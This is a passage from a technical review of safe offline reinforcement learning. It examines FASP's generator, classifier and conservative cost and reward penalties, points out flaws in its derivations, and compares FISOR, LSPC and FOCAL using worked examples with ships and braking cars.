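The generator is a conditional variational autoencoder, the type of network that CPQ uses to detect unseen actions. CPQ's version reconstructs only an action in a given state, whereas FASP's encoder compresses the state and action together into a short code, from which its decoder reconstructs the pair. Both networks also receive a condition $\psi = (\kappa, F)$, where $F$ is the feasibility score and $\kappa$ is the remaining cost:

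$$\kappa_t = c_t + c_{t+1} + \dots + c_T, \qquad \kappa_{t+1} = \kappa_t - c_t.$$

A voyage that spends five minutes in a restricted zone starts with $\kappa = 5$. After two of those minutes $\kappa$ is 3, and it is 0 once the ship has left the zone for the last time. Tao and colleagues call this number a cost budget, although it measures the time the ship went on to spend in the zone rather than a limit set for the crew.

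The two parts of the condition carry different information. For example, a ship with $\kappa = 5$ and $F = 0$ will enter the zone, but not soon, while a ship with $\kappa = 1$ and $F = 0.95$ is one step away from its only remaining violation.

In the standard form, which Keswani and colleagues also use, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,\psi) \sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid s,a,\psi)}\big[\log p(s,a \mid z,\psi)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid s,a,\psi)\,\|\,p(z \mid \psi)\big)\Big].$$

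Here $q$ is the encoder, $p(s,a \mid z,\psi)$ is the decoder and $z$ is the code, which has 64 numbers in FASP. The first term is higher when the decoder reconstructs the pair accurately. The second penalises codes whose distribution differs from a reference distribution $p(z \mid \psi)$, usually a standard normal. For a single code number with mean $m$ and standard deviation 1, the difference is $m^2/2$, so it is 0 for a mean of 0 and 2 for a mean of 2. FASP sets the weight $\beta$ to 0.5. (The formula in the FASP paper lacks the first logarithm and has a stray one in the second term, probably by mistake.)

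The penalty lets the decoder work on its own after training. A program can draw a random code from the reference distribution, choose a condition and decode the two into a new pair. The condition $(0, 0)$ should give a pair in which a ship is on an ordinary course in open water, and $(5, 0.95)$ should give one in which a ship is about to enter the zone.

The best evidence that such pairs help comes from CCAC. When Guo and colleagues removed the generator and classifier, costs rose substantially and rewards fell moderately on two groups of simulated robot tasks. Unsafe pairs taken directly from the records were a limited substitute for the generated pairs, and adding them to the generated pairs changed little. Tao and colleagues set out to test how important their out-of-distribution component is, but their experiments vary the amount of data and the safety threshold and never remove the component.

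### Deciding which pairs are unsafe

A decoder can produce a safe pair even when the condition describes a dangerous one, so FASP checks each generated pair with a classifier $h(s,a \mid \kappa)$. The classifier learns from the safety labels of the recorded pairs, with $y = 1$ for "unsafe" and $y = 0$ for "safe". It minimises the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions,

$$-y \log h(s,a \mid \kappa) - (1-y)\log\big(1 - h(s,a \mid \kappa)\big).$$

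For an unsafe pair, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and an output of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3.

The classifier trains on each recorded pair and on the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, with the same label. Tao and colleagues justify this by assuming, as the CCAC paper does, that reconstructions are close to the originals and that similar actions in similar states lead to similar numbers of violations. The second assumption fails at the edge of the unsafe region. For the driver in the previous section who never brakes at 20 m/s, the label changes 26 metres from the wall. If the autoencoder reconstructs a distance of 25 metres as 27, the classifier trains on an unsafe label for a safe distance. This blurs the boundary by about the size of the reconstruction error but does no harm further away.

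The classifier's third input, the remaining cost $\kappa$, is a bigger problem. If $\kappa = 0$, the rest of the recording contains no cost, so the feasibility score is 0 and the label is always "safe". If the classifier receives each pair's own $\kappa$, as the training algorithm indicates, it can learn that $\kappa = 0$ means safe without using the state or action. It could then accept a generated pair in which a ship is about to run aground if the condition came from a voyage with no further violations.

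The damage should be limited, because a good generator rarely produces such a ship under that condition. When $\kappa$ is positive, the label depends on how soon the next violation comes, so the classifier needs the state and the action. CCAC mostly avoids the problem by drawing a second budget at random from the data. It labels a pair unsafe if its remaining cost exceeds that budget, and gives the classifier only the random budget.

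### Generating pairs unlike the data

Generated pairs that the classifier marks as unsafe form one of FASP's two penalised sets. The other contains out-of-distribution pairs. To produce them, Tao and colleagues give the decoder conditions just outside the recorded range:

$$\kappa_p \in \{\kappa_{\max} + \delta_\kappa,\; \kappa_{\min} - \delta_\kappa\}, \qquad F_p \in \{F_{\max} + \delta_F,\; F_{\min} - \delta_F\}.$$

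If the remaining cost in the data ranges from 0 to 40 and the score from 0 to 1, the decoder might receive $\kappa_p = 41$ and $F_p = 1.05$, or $\kappa_p = -1$ and $F_p = -0.05$. Tao and colleagues argue that these conditions correspond in theory to the region outside the data, because none of them occurs in training.

Most of these conditions can't occur. A voyage could have a remaining cost of 41 but not a negative one, and if costs are 0 or 1, the score must stay between 0 and 1. An unseen condition also doesn't guarantee an unseen pair, because a small change to a network's input usually changes its output only slightly. A score of 1.05 may produce much the same ship as a score of 1.

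FASP therefore tests each candidate $x = (s,a)$ by passing it through the encoder and decoder again. If the result is $\hat x$, the reconstruction error is

$$\varrho = \|x - \hat x\|^2,$$

and FASP keeps the candidate only if the error is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and only the speed changes. A car at 20 m/s that comes back as 20.2 has an error of 0.04, so FASP discards it as too ordinary. A car at 45 m/s that comes back as 40 has an error of 25, so FASP adds it to the penalised set. Tao and colleagues suggest the 95th percentile of the errors on the training data as a threshold. Their settings list the value 0.98, but don't make clear whether this is a percentile or an error.

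At the 95th percentile, one in twenty recorded pairs would also count as out-of-distribution, so a high error is imperfect evidence that a pair is out-of-distribution. A low error is even weaker evidence that a pair is in-distribution, because the candidates come from the same decoder that the test uses, and an autoencoder may reproduce its own outputs well even when they are unlike the recorded data.

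FASP's generator does not use the policy, so the state-action pairs it generates may not include the ones the policy will choose. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) penalises unseen actions in recorded states, because training uses the values of those actions. CPQ penalises unseen actions that the policy proposes. With FASP, the policy could learn to steer between two tankers in a recorded state while the generator produces ships moving at impossible speeds in other states.

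Generating states as well as actions may help because a deployed policy can reach states missing from the dataset. Guo and colleagues present their generator as a way to prepare for both unseen states and unseen actions, and FASP also trains the policy on the generated states. Its penalties therefore cover more situations than CPQ's, but they may miss the overestimated actions that the policy is most likely to choose.

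### Raising the cost estimates

Let $d(s,a)$ be the density of a pair in the records and $\nu(s,a)$ its density in the two penalised sets together. The cost critic solves

$$\min_{Q_c}\; \mathbb{E}_{d}\big[(Q_c - \mathcal{T}^{\pi}Q_c)^2\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\nu}[Q_c] \ge \epsilon_c,$$

where $\mathcal{T}^{\pi}Q_c$ is the Bellman target under the current policy. The critic has to fit the recorded costs while its average estimate for the generated pairs stays at or above $\epsilon_c$.

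A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ turns the constraint into part of the loss. If $Q_k$ is the critic after $k$ updates and the problem is small enough for a table of values, the loss is

$$\sum_{s,a} d\,\big(Q - \mathcal{T}^{\pi}Q_k\big)^2 - \lambda\Big(\sum_{s,a}\nu\, Q - \epsilon_c\Big).$$

Setting the derivative for one pair to zero gives $2d\,(Q - \mathcal{T}^{\pi}Q_k) - \lambda\nu = 0$, so the next estimate is

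$$Q_{k+1}(s,a) = \mathcal{T}^{\pi}Q_k(s,a) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\cdot\frac{\nu(s,a)}{d(s,a)}.$$

If $\lambda = 4$ and a pair is three times as common among the generated pairs as in the records, the update adds $\frac{4}{2} \times 3 = 6$ to the pair's target.

CPQ adds a similar term but uses only the probabilities of actions. Both terms reverse the sign of the one in conservative Q-learning, in which Kumar and colleagues subtract a density ratio from reward estimates.

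#### How the penalty spreads

Repeated updates settle at the fixed point

$$\hat Q_c = Q_c^{\pi} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,(I - \gamma P^{\pi})^{-1}\,\frac{\nu}{d}.$$

$Q_c^{\pi}$ is the policy's true future cost, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $P^{\pi}$ contains the probabilities of moving from each pair to every other pair under the policy. The inverse is a sum over future steps,

$$(I - \gamma P^{\pi})^{-1} = I + \gamma P^{\pi} + \gamma^2 (P^{\pi})^2 + \dots,$$

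so the critic behaves as if the policy paid an extra cost of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\cdot\frac{\nu}{d}$ each time it reached a penalised pair. A ship stuck in a state with an extra cost of 6 per step would have an estimate $6/(1 - 0.99) = 600$ too high.

More often, the policy passes through a penalised pair once. If that pair has an extra cost of 6 and the policy is certain to reach it, earlier estimates rise by these amounts:

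| Steps before the penalised pair | Increase in estimated cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 |
| 10 | 5.43 |
| 50 | 3.63 |
| 100 | 2.20 |

If the policy has only a 10% chance of reaching the pair, the increase ten steps earlier is 0.54 instead of 5.43.

The effect on earlier states therefore depends on the policy. Once the policy learns to turn away in time, it no longer reaches the penalised pair, and later updates remove the increase from the earlier states. In an unrecoverable state, the policy can't avoid danger, so the increase remains if the generated pairs cover the dangers ahead. With exact updates, the critic could detect dangers beyond the 13 steps that FASP's labels cover. Updates also carry recorded costs back to earlier states, so an ordinary cost critic can do this too.

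#### Problems with the derivation

The objective in the FASP paper mistakenly averages the Bellman error over generated state-action pairs as well as recorded ones. The error can't be computed for generated pairs because a Bellman target needs a cost and a next state, but the decoder outputs only a state and an action, and FASP has no model to predict what happens next. Averaging over recorded pairs alone fixes this. The proof already uses that average, as do CCAC and the formulas above, so the derivation still holds.

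Dividing by $d$ is a bigger problem, as it is in CPQ's proof. Tao et al. assume that $d$ is positive even for out-of-distribution pairs. Kumar et al. and Guo et al. restrict their theorems to penalised pairs with nonzero probability in the data.

If $d = 0$ for a pair, its Bellman error disappears from the loss. Only $-\lambda\nu Q$ is left, which keeps falling as $Q$ rises, so a tabular $Q$ has no finite solution for that pair. Large estimates for such pairs could also undo the penalty on other pairs. Suppose 1% of the generated pairs have no density in the data. Raising their estimates to $100\,\epsilon_c$ would satisfy the constraint even if the estimates for the other 99% were zero. The multiplier could then fall to zero, and the penalty would no longer raise the estimates for unsafe pairs that resemble the data.

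A neural network is unlikely to fail this completely, because raising its output for one pair also raises it for similar pairs. The formula no longer predicts how much the output increases for unseen pairs, but it still correctly predicts an increase, because without recorded outcomes for those pairs, little in the loss offsets it.

The average in the constraint causes a further problem, even when every density is positive. Suppose $\epsilon_c = 10$ and the generator produces two pairs equally often. One makes up 10% of the records and the other 90%. If both have a true cost of 0 and neither leads to the other or back to itself, a multiplier of 7.2 gives the estimates

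$$\frac{7.2}{2}\cdot\frac{0.5}{0.1} = 18 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{7.2}{2}\cdot\frac{0.5}{0.9} = 2.$$

The average is 10, so the constraint holds, but the estimate for the common pair is far below 10.

Proposition 2 in the paper promises an estimate of at least $\epsilon_c$ for each generated pair if the multiplier is large enough. The stated condition misplaces a matrix, but a simpler one is sufficient for pairs with positive density:

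$$\lambda \ge 2\,\big(\epsilon_c - Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)\big)\,\frac{d(s,a)}{\nu(s,a)}.$$

In the example, this requires $\lambda = 36$ for the common pair, which would raise the rare pair's estimate to 90. Training would not go that far, because the multiplier stops rising once the average reaches 10.

The constraint is therefore weakest for dangerous behaviour that is common in the data, where it is also least necessary. If crews often cut through the restricted zone, the records contain the cost, and the critic can learn it from them.

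Kumar and colleagues also include the error from limited data, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records for a state-action pair. Tao and colleagues treat the Bellman target as exact. With few records, the target may be too low by more than the penalty adds, so a reliable version would need a larger multiplier.

CCAC's measurements suggest that the constraint works on average. Guo and colleagues found that the mean estimated cost was above the threshold for generated pairs that the classifier flagged, and below it for recorded pairs within the cost budget. They recommend a threshold above the largest remaining cost in the data. Tao and colleagues don't list a value for $\epsilon_c$, although FASP also uses it as the upper limit on the policy's estimated cost.

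### Lowering the reward estimates

A high cost estimate deters the policy only if cost has enough weight in its objective. FASP's policy maximises $Q_r - \lambda_a Q_c$, where the multiplier $\lambda_a$ falls when the estimated cost is below the limit. Suppose steering between two tankers has an estimated reward of 60 and a cost that FASP has raised to 15, while turning to port has a reward of 42 and a cost of 6. The scores are equal when $\lambda_a = 2$:

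$$60 - 2 \times 15 = 42 - 2 \times 6 = 30.$$

At any lower multiplier, the policy chooses the gap. If the gap's estimated reward were below 42, the policy would not choose it at any multiplier. FASP's second penalty is meant to lower that estimate.

The reward critic has to fit the recorded rewards while keeping its average estimate for generated pairs low:

$$\min_{Q_r}\; \mathbb{E}_{d}\big[(Q_r - \mathcal{T}^{\pi}Q_r)^2\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\nu}[Q_r] \le \epsilon_r.$$

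The multiplier term that belongs to this constraint is $+\lambda_r(\mathbb{E}_\nu[Q_r] - \epsilon_r)$. The same derivation as before then gives

$$Q_{k+1}(s,a) = \mathcal{T}^{\pi}Q_k(s,a) - \frac{\lambda_r}{2}\cdot\frac{\nu(s,a)}{d(s,a)}.$$

In the FASP paper, however, the term has a minus sign, as in the cost critic's loss. Lowering the loss then requires raising $Q_r$, so a multiplier of 4 and a density ratio of 3 would add 6 to the estimated reward of a dangerous pair instead of subtracting 6. If the average estimate started above $\epsilon_r$, the multiplier would fall to zero, removing the penalty. If it started below, training would raise it to $\epsilon_r$.

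This looks like a copying error from the cost formula, since Tao and colleagues describe the penalty as reducing rewards. The corrected version is well grounded in conservative Q-learning and has the same limits on density and averages as the cost penalty.

FASP's good benchmark scores don't reveal which sign its experiments used for the reward penalty, because CCAC, a similar method, works without one. CCAC trains its reward critic with the ordinary Bellman error. Guo and colleagues argue that high cost estimates already keep the policy close to the data. As a check, they trained the reward critic with implicit Q-learning instead, which avoids evaluating unseen actions. Across five tasks, the average normalised reward changed from 0.91 to 0.90 and the average normalised cost from 0.47 to 0.43.

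The result suggests that extra caution about reward adds little once cost estimates are high. This may not hold for FASP, because implicit Q-learning doesn't lower the reward of generated pairs, and the tests didn't isolate cases where the cost multiplier is small.

### How low must the reward be?

Tao and colleagues derive a value for $\epsilon_r$ by assuming that every unrecoverable state leads to a violation within $H^*$ steps, whatever the controller does. The assumption and the bound come from *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022). Its method, SMBPO, learns by acting and trains a model to predict the next state. It uses the model to simulate short runs and penalises those that end in a violation.

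Suppose rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and that after a violation the controller receives $-C$ at every step forever. An unsafe action leads to a violation within $H^*$ steps. At best, it earns $r_{\max}$ for $H^*$ steps and $-C$ from then on:

$$r_{\max}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{H^*}}{1-\gamma} \;-\; C\,\frac{\gamma^{H^*}}{1-\gamma}.$$

A safe action leads to a state from which the controller can avoid violations forever, so it's worth at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. The worst safe action beats the best unsafe one if

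$$r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H^*}) - C\gamma^{H^*} < r_{\min}, \quad \text{or} \quad C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}.$$

FASP writes the penalty as a negative reward, $\epsilon_r = -C$, which gives

$$\epsilon_r < r_{\max} - \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}}.$$

The longer a violation can be delayed, the more reward an unsafe action can collect first and the more discounting shrinks the penalty. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is:

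| $H^*$ | Reward per step after a violation | Equivalent critic value |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | −0.15 | −15 |
| 100 | −1.7 | −173 |
| 500 | −151 | −15,120 |

#### Rewards per step and critic values

The last column is the discounted sum of the same penalty at every future step, which equals the reward per step divided by $1-\gamma$. Thomas and colleagues make this conversion when they train their critic, giving a state that breaks a constraint the value $-C/(1-\gamma)$. Tao and colleagues use $\epsilon_r$ for both quantities. It is a reward per step in their proof and an upper limit on the critic's output in the training objective.

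Whether this matters depends on which pairs get the penalty. If every unsafe pair had an estimate of −0.15 or lower, no conversion would be necessary, because a safe action is worth at least 0 in this example. But if only the violation itself had this estimate, an unsafe action 14 steps earlier could still be worth

$$\frac{1 - 0.99^{14}}{1 - 0.99} + 0.99^{14} \times (-0.15) \approx 13.0.$$

The policy would prefer the unsafe action to a safe action worth 10. With −15.1 at the violation, that action is worth at most about 0.

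FASP falls between these cases. Its labels cover the last 13 steps before a recorded violation, and its constraint applies only to the average over generated pairs. For unsafe actions before those steps, FASP relies on the value that Bellman updates carry back, so the conversion matters there.

#### Choosing the delay and the reward range

The feasibility label doesn't determine $H^*$, which is a property of the car or ship and not of the recordings. Thomas and colleagues also use a braking car as an example, and note that the time it needs to stop limits how far ahead the controller has to plan. At 20 m/s and just under 40 metres from the wall, the car from the earlier sections can delay the crash for almost four seconds by braking fully. With steps of 0.1 seconds, $H^*$ is therefore about 40. A penalty calculated for 14 steps, even after conversion to −15.1, leaves the unsafe action with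 a possible value of

$$\frac{1 - 0.99^{40}}{1 - 0.99} + 0.99^{40} \times (-15.1) \approx 23.$$

This could beat a safe but slow approach worth 20. A penalty of about −50 would correct the ranking.

The reward range can cause a similar error. Thomas and colleagues use the lowest and highest rewards in the whole problem, but Tao and colleagues define them over the $H^*$ steps before the violation. Suppose a dangerous sprint earns between 0.8 and 1 per step, while a safe route earns 0.2. With $H^* = 14$, the sprint's own range gives a bound of

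$$1 - \frac{1 - 0.8}{0.99^{14}} \approx 0.77.$$

A "penalty" of 0.7 per step would meet this bound and still give a higher return than the safe route. With 0.2 as the lowest reward, the bound is about 0.08, and any smaller value ranks the safe route higher.

The original result holds when transitions are deterministic, $H^*$ has a known upper limit, and the values for the problem with penalties are exact. Thomas and colleagues also prove a version for learned models. If the model predicts a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, the critic can compute values using the worst state in the set. If the best action's value is still at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, that action is safe.

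FASP has no model for such a check, and its learned critics satisfy the reward limit only on average. In FASP, the bound can therefore guide how strong to make the penalty, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy will choose a safe action.

Even as a guide, it becomes impractical when delays are long. Without penalties, the critic's values in this example lie between 0 and 100. With $H^* = 500$, the same network would also have to represent values near −15,120, where a 1% error is about 151.

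## How is a policy built from safety labels and value estimates?

FASP combines its reward and cost critics with a Lagrange multiplier, so a high estimated reward can outweigh a high estimated cost. FISOR, FOCAL, MoViL and BCRL use safety estimates instead of a multiplier to separate acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, and reward matters only among the acceptable ones. The methods differ in how they train the policy and whether they check its actions again at run time.

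### FISOR: reward in viable states, least violation elsewhere

Like RCRL, FISOR trains the policy to maximise reward safely in viable states and to minimise the worst violation in unrecoverable ones. RCRL's critics evaluate the current policy, so they go out of date whenever it changes. FISOR's critics instead estimate the best outcome the recorded actions allow. They don't depend on the policy, so FISOR can train them separately.

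FISOR then computes two advantages, which compare an action with the value of the state:

$$A_r(s,a) = Q_r(s,a) - V_r(s), \qquad A_h(s,a) = Q_h(s,a) - V_h(s).$$

A high $A_r$ means a good action for reward, and a low $A_h$ means a safe one. Zheng and colleagues show that the best policy that stays near the data is the behaviour policy multiplied by a weight, $\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\, w(s,a)$, with

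$$w(s,a) = \begin{cases} e^{\alpha_1 A_r(s,a)}\;\mathbb{1}(Q_h(s,a) \le 0) & \text{if } V_h(s) \le 0, \\ e^{-\alpha_2 A_h(s,a)} & \text{if } V_h(s) > 0. \end{cases}$$

FISOR sets $\alpha_1 = 3$ and $\alpha_2 = 5$ on every task, and caps the exponentials at 100 and 150.

Suppose a car is 45 metres from a wall at 20 m/s, and coasting, braking at 4 m/s² and full braking are equally common in the data. Coasting for another second makes a crash unavoidable, so its weight is 0 however much reward it earns. If braking at 4 m/s² has a reward advantage of 0.2 and full braking has one of −0.3, their weights are $e^{0.6} = 1.82$ and $e^{-0.9} = 0.41$. The policy brakes at 4 m/s² 82% of the time and fully otherwise. At 30 metres, a crash is certain, so reward no longer affects the weights. If full braking and coasting are the only two actions, with $A_h$ of −0.4 and 0.4, their weights are 7.4 and 0.14,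 and the policy brakes fully 98% of the time.

The rule for unrecoverable states also limits the harm from some wrong labels. In the earlier example where half of the drivers avoided a crash, FISOR wrongly labelled the state unrecoverable, with a value of 1.6. The safe actions had $Q_h = -1$, so their $A_h$ was −2.6 and they received the maximum weight of 150. The other actions received a weight of practically zero. The policy therefore still copies the drivers who avoided the crash, but it no longer favours the higher-reward actions among theirs.

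Separate training can reduce the reward a policy earns. FISOR's reward critic learns from all the records, so its estimates can include rewards from later actions that break constraints. Suppose an eastern route earns 100 if the ship cuts through a restricted zone and 40 if it goes round, while a western route earns 60 without a violation. The critic values the eastern route at 100, so the policy sends the ship east. The safety rule then excludes the shortcut, and the ship earns 40 instead of 60. CPQ avoids this mistake by filtering unsafe actions out of its reward estimates.

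Zheng and colleagues also point out a gap in the safety argument. A policy stays safe if it chooses only actions with $Q_h \le 0$ in every state it reaches, but training can apply this rule only in recorded states.

### Training a diffusion model with the weights

FISOR represents its policy with a diffusion model, a network that generates an action by starting from random noise and removing the noise in several steps. To train it, a program takes a recorded action $a$, draws noise $z$ from a standard normal distribution and mixes the two:

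$$a_t = k_t\, a + \sigma_t\, z.$$

The fixed numbers $k_t$ and $\sigma_t$ determine how noisy the action is at step $t$. The network $z_\theta$ receives the noisy action, the state and the step number, and learns to predict the noise. FISOR multiplies each squared error by the weight of the recorded action:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\, w(s,a)\; \|z - z_\theta(a_t, s, t)\|^2 \,\big].$$

For example, a braking command of 0.5 with $k_t = 0.8$, $\sigma_t = 0.6$ and noise $z = 1$ becomes 1.0. If the network predicts noise of 0.7, the squared error is 0.09, and a weight of 1.82 raises it to 0.16.

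Without weights, the model would learn to imitate the behaviour policy. A record with a weight of 3 has the same effect on the loss as three copies with a weight of 1, so weighted training is equivalent to ordinary training on a dataset in which good actions are more common and unsafe ones are missing. Zheng and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data and a large enough network, the weighted model generates actions from exactly the policy in the formula. Earlier methods often trained a second network to steer the noise removal, which is difficult because that network has to evaluate actions at every noise level.

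A diffusion model can represent several separate groups of good actions, such as passing an island to the north or to the south. If half of the crews took each route, a single normal distribution fitted to their actions would have its mean in between, and the policy might steer the ship toward the island.

### The safest of 16 actions

The trained model can still generate unsafe actions, because a network's output for one state also depends on what it learned from similar states. At run time, FISOR therefore generates 16 candidate actions and executes the one with the lowest $Q_h$, which is the one the critic rates safest. If each candidate independently had a 50% chance of being unsafe and the critic ranked them correctly, FISOR would execute an unsafe action only when all 16 were unsafe, or about once in 65,000 decisions.

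The critic doesn't always rank the candidate actions correctly, and choosing the one with the lowest of 16 estimates favours actions whose danger it underestimates. FISOR limits this effect by drawing the candidates from a policy that stays near the data. It can also lose reward, because it takes the candidate rated safest even when several are safe. On CarPush1, where a simulated car must push a box to a goal, Zheng and colleagues found that using more candidates made the policy more cautious but had little effect on whether it met the cost limit.

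### What FISOR's ablations show

Zheng and colleagues removed parts of FISOR one at a time on six tasks with a simulated car. The table gives the normalised cost, with a cost limit of 10 per episode:

| Task | Full FISOR | Zero weight in unrecoverable states | Normal distribution instead of diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton1 | 0.26 | 4.61 | 0.72 |
| CarButton2 | 0.58 | 6.53 | 1.73 |
| CarPush1 | 0.28 | 0.86 | 1.21 |
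| CarPush2 | 0.89 | 3.10 | 4.45 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.83 | 4.00 | 2.71 |
| CarGoal2 | 0.33 | 5.46 | 2.82 |

Without the rule for unrecoverable states, the average cost on CarButton1 rises from about 3 to 46 per episode, and the cost exceeds the limit on five of the six tasks. The policy therefore often reaches states that FISOR labels unrecoverable, and its actions there strongly affect the cost. But removing the rule gives these states zero weight in training, so the network has to extrapolate its actions there. The experiment shows that the policy needs some training in these states, but not how much better FISOR's rule is than, say, plain imitation.

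Another variant used an ordinary cost critic to find the viable states. Its reward was lower than FISOR's on each of eight other tasks. For a simulated car on a straight course, normalised reward fell from 0.73 to −0.33. Small errors in the cost critic make this variant treat many viable states as unrecoverable, and the policy ignores reward in those states.

### LSPC: choosing within a space of safe actions

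Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build safety into the network that generates the actions. Their method, LSPC, uses a conditional variational autoencoder, whose decoder turns a state and a short code into an action. LSPC trains it on the recorded actions with the weight

$$e^{\lambda (V_c(s) - Q_c(s,a))},$$

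where $V_c$ and $Q_c$ are ordinary estimates of future cost. With $\lambda = 1$, an action that costs 2 less than the state's value has a weight of 7.4, and one that costs 2 more has a weight of 0.14. After training, codes near zero should produce the most typical low-cost actions.

The cautious version, LSPC-S, draws random codes from a region around zero. The other version, LSPC-O, trains another network to choose codes that lead to high reward. The decoder stays fixed, and a squashing function keeps every number in the code between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. If many crews with low safety costs passed an island on either side, LSPC-O can learn to take the faster side, but a rare and dangerous shortcut should lie outside the permitted range.

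The weights depend only on how actions compare within the same state. If every recorded action in a state is dangerous, the decoder learns the least dangerous ones, and the restriction on codes can't exclude them. LSPC also has no direct link between $\epsilon$ and the cost limit, which Koirala and colleagues name as a main limitation. A smaller range doesn't always mean lower cost. On a task where a two-legged robot must keep below a speed limit, LSPC-S had a normalised cost of 1.28 and LSPC-O had 0.02.

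Koirala and colleagues prove a bound on how far the policy's cost can exceed the limit $l$:

$$J_c(\pi) - l \;\le\; \frac{2\,C_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{\varepsilon_1}{2}} + \sqrt{\tfrac{\varepsilon_2}{2}}\right).$$

$C_{\max}$ is the highest cost of a single step. The proof assumes that the learned policy differs from the decoder's safe policy by at most $\varepsilon_1$, and that the safe policy differs from the best permitted policy by at most $\varepsilon_2$, both measured as Kullback-Leibler divergence. With $C_{\max} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and both differences at 0.01, the bound is 2,828, although discounted cost cannot exceed 100. Both differences would have to be below about 0.00001 for the bound to fall below 100.

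### FOCAL: following the critic's slope

FOCAL combines FISOR's labels with the kind of network that LSPC uses. Keswani and colleagues object to the exponential weights in both earlier methods because small errors in the critics can change the weights enormously. FOCAL instead moves each recorded action a little in the direction that improves the critic's estimate. For a recorded action $a$ and the network's reconstruction $\hat a$, the main part of the loss is

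$$\begin{aligned} \|a - \hat a\|^2 - \lambda_r\, Q_r(s,\hat a) & \quad \text{for safe actions in viable states,} \\ \|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda_h\, Q_h(s,\hat a) & \quad \text{for unsafe actions in unrecoverable states.} \end{aligned}$$

FOCAL skips all other records. The squared distance keeps the new action close to the recorded one. Each record uses only one critic, so FOCAL needs no weight for trading off reward against danger. The factors $\lambda_r$ and $\lambda_h$ are 2.5 divided by the average size of the critic's estimates, which makes the method insensitive to the scale of the rewards.

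Setting the derivative of the first loss to zero gives the action that training aims for:

$$\hat a = a + \frac{\lambda_r}{2}\,\nabla_{\hat a} Q_r(s,\hat a).$$

Suppose a crew turned by 5 degrees, $\lambda_r$ is 0.5, and the estimated reward rises by 4 for each further degree. The target is then a turn of 6 degrees.

This step can cross the safety boundary. If the 5-degree turn has $Q_h = -0.2$ and $Q_h$ rises by 0.3 per degree, a one-degree step gives a target with $Q_h = 0.1$, which counts as unsafe. Keswani and colleagues leave the safety critic out of the first loss because including it could push the policy far inside the safe region and reduce its reward. They prove that the step increases $Q_h$ by at most $\lambda_r L_r L_h / 2$, where $L_r$ and $L_h$ are the steepest slopes of the reward and safety critics. The bound covers the training targets but not the actions that the policy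 generates later.

#### Exponential and linear errors

Suppose the true advantage of an action is 0, so its correct weight is 1. With FISOR's $\alpha_1 = 3$, an error of 1 in the estimated advantage changes the weight to $e^3 = 20$, and an error of 2 changes it to 403. If the error is normal with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the variance of the weight is

$$e^{9\sigma^2}\big(e^{9\sigma^2} - 1\big).$$

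This is about 80 for $\sigma = 0.5$ and about 66 million for $\sigma = 1$, so a few records with lucky errors can dominate training.

In FOCAL, the critic's estimates enter the update directly. Keswani and colleagues prove that the variance of the update is at most

$$\lambda^2\, F\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat a}\big[\sigma^2(s,\hat a)\big],$$

where $F$ measures how strongly the generated actions respond to the network's parameters. Doubling every error multiplies this bound by four. An error that is the same for every action in a state has no effect at all, because it doesn't change the slope.

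The comparison is less favourable to FOCAL in practice because the exponential result applies only to uncapped weights. FISOR caps its weights at 100, so the variance of a weight can't exceed 2,500. The drawback of the cap is that every action with an estimated advantage above 1.54 gets the same weight. FOCAL also loses some protection against unseen actions, because it needs the critic's slope at actions that may differ slightly from any recorded one, whereas FISOR's weights use the critic's estimates for recorded actions.

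Keswani and colleagues tested the difference by replacing the critic's slope in FOCAL with capped exponential weights, using FISOR's caps, and leaving the rest unchanged. On two tasks, one with a four-legged robot and one with a drone, the cost then varied more during training and exceeded the limit several times. With the critic's slope, it stayed below the limit. Such variation matters offline because nobody can test the policy in the real world to decide when to stop training.

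#### Choosing an action at run time

FOCAL also generates 16 candidates, but unlike FISOR it executes the one with the highest estimated reward among those with $Q_h \le 0$. If none qualifies, it executes the one with the lowest $Q_h$.

The spread of the random codes is $-V_h(s)$, limited to the range from 0.1 to 1, so it is 1 for a state with a safety value of −1 and 0.1 for a state at the boundary. Keswani and colleagues intend the narrower spread near danger to produce more typical actions there. On a drone task, normalised cost was 0.58 with the variable spread, compared with 0.80, 1.26 and 1.33 with fixed spreads of 1, 0.5 and 0.1. The narrowest fixed spread had the highest cost, perhaps because similar candidates leave the filter little to choose from.

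The filter depends on the safety critic, which makes many mistakes. On three tasks, Keswani and colleagues found that the critic had labelled the executed action safe in 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps that came before a violation in the same episode. Some of these labels may have been right, with a later action causing the violation. Across five tasks, the critic also labelled the executed action unsafe in 9% to 32% of the steps that no violation followed. FOCAL executes an action labelled unsafe only when no candidate passes the filter, so it often used its fallback unnecessarily. Keswani and colleagues conclude that FOCAL can't guarantee safety at every step.

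FOCAL is much faster than FISOR because it generates an action in one pass through the network. For 1,000 steps of a simulated walking robot, including the simulation, FOCAL took 1.43 seconds and FISOR took about 18. FISOR removes noise in five steps, which alone doesn't explain a twelvefold difference, so differences in software probably contribute too. At about 18 milliseconds per decision, FISOR is fast enough to steer a ship but too slow for a robot that needs hundreds of commands per second.

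### MoViL: imitate, then check

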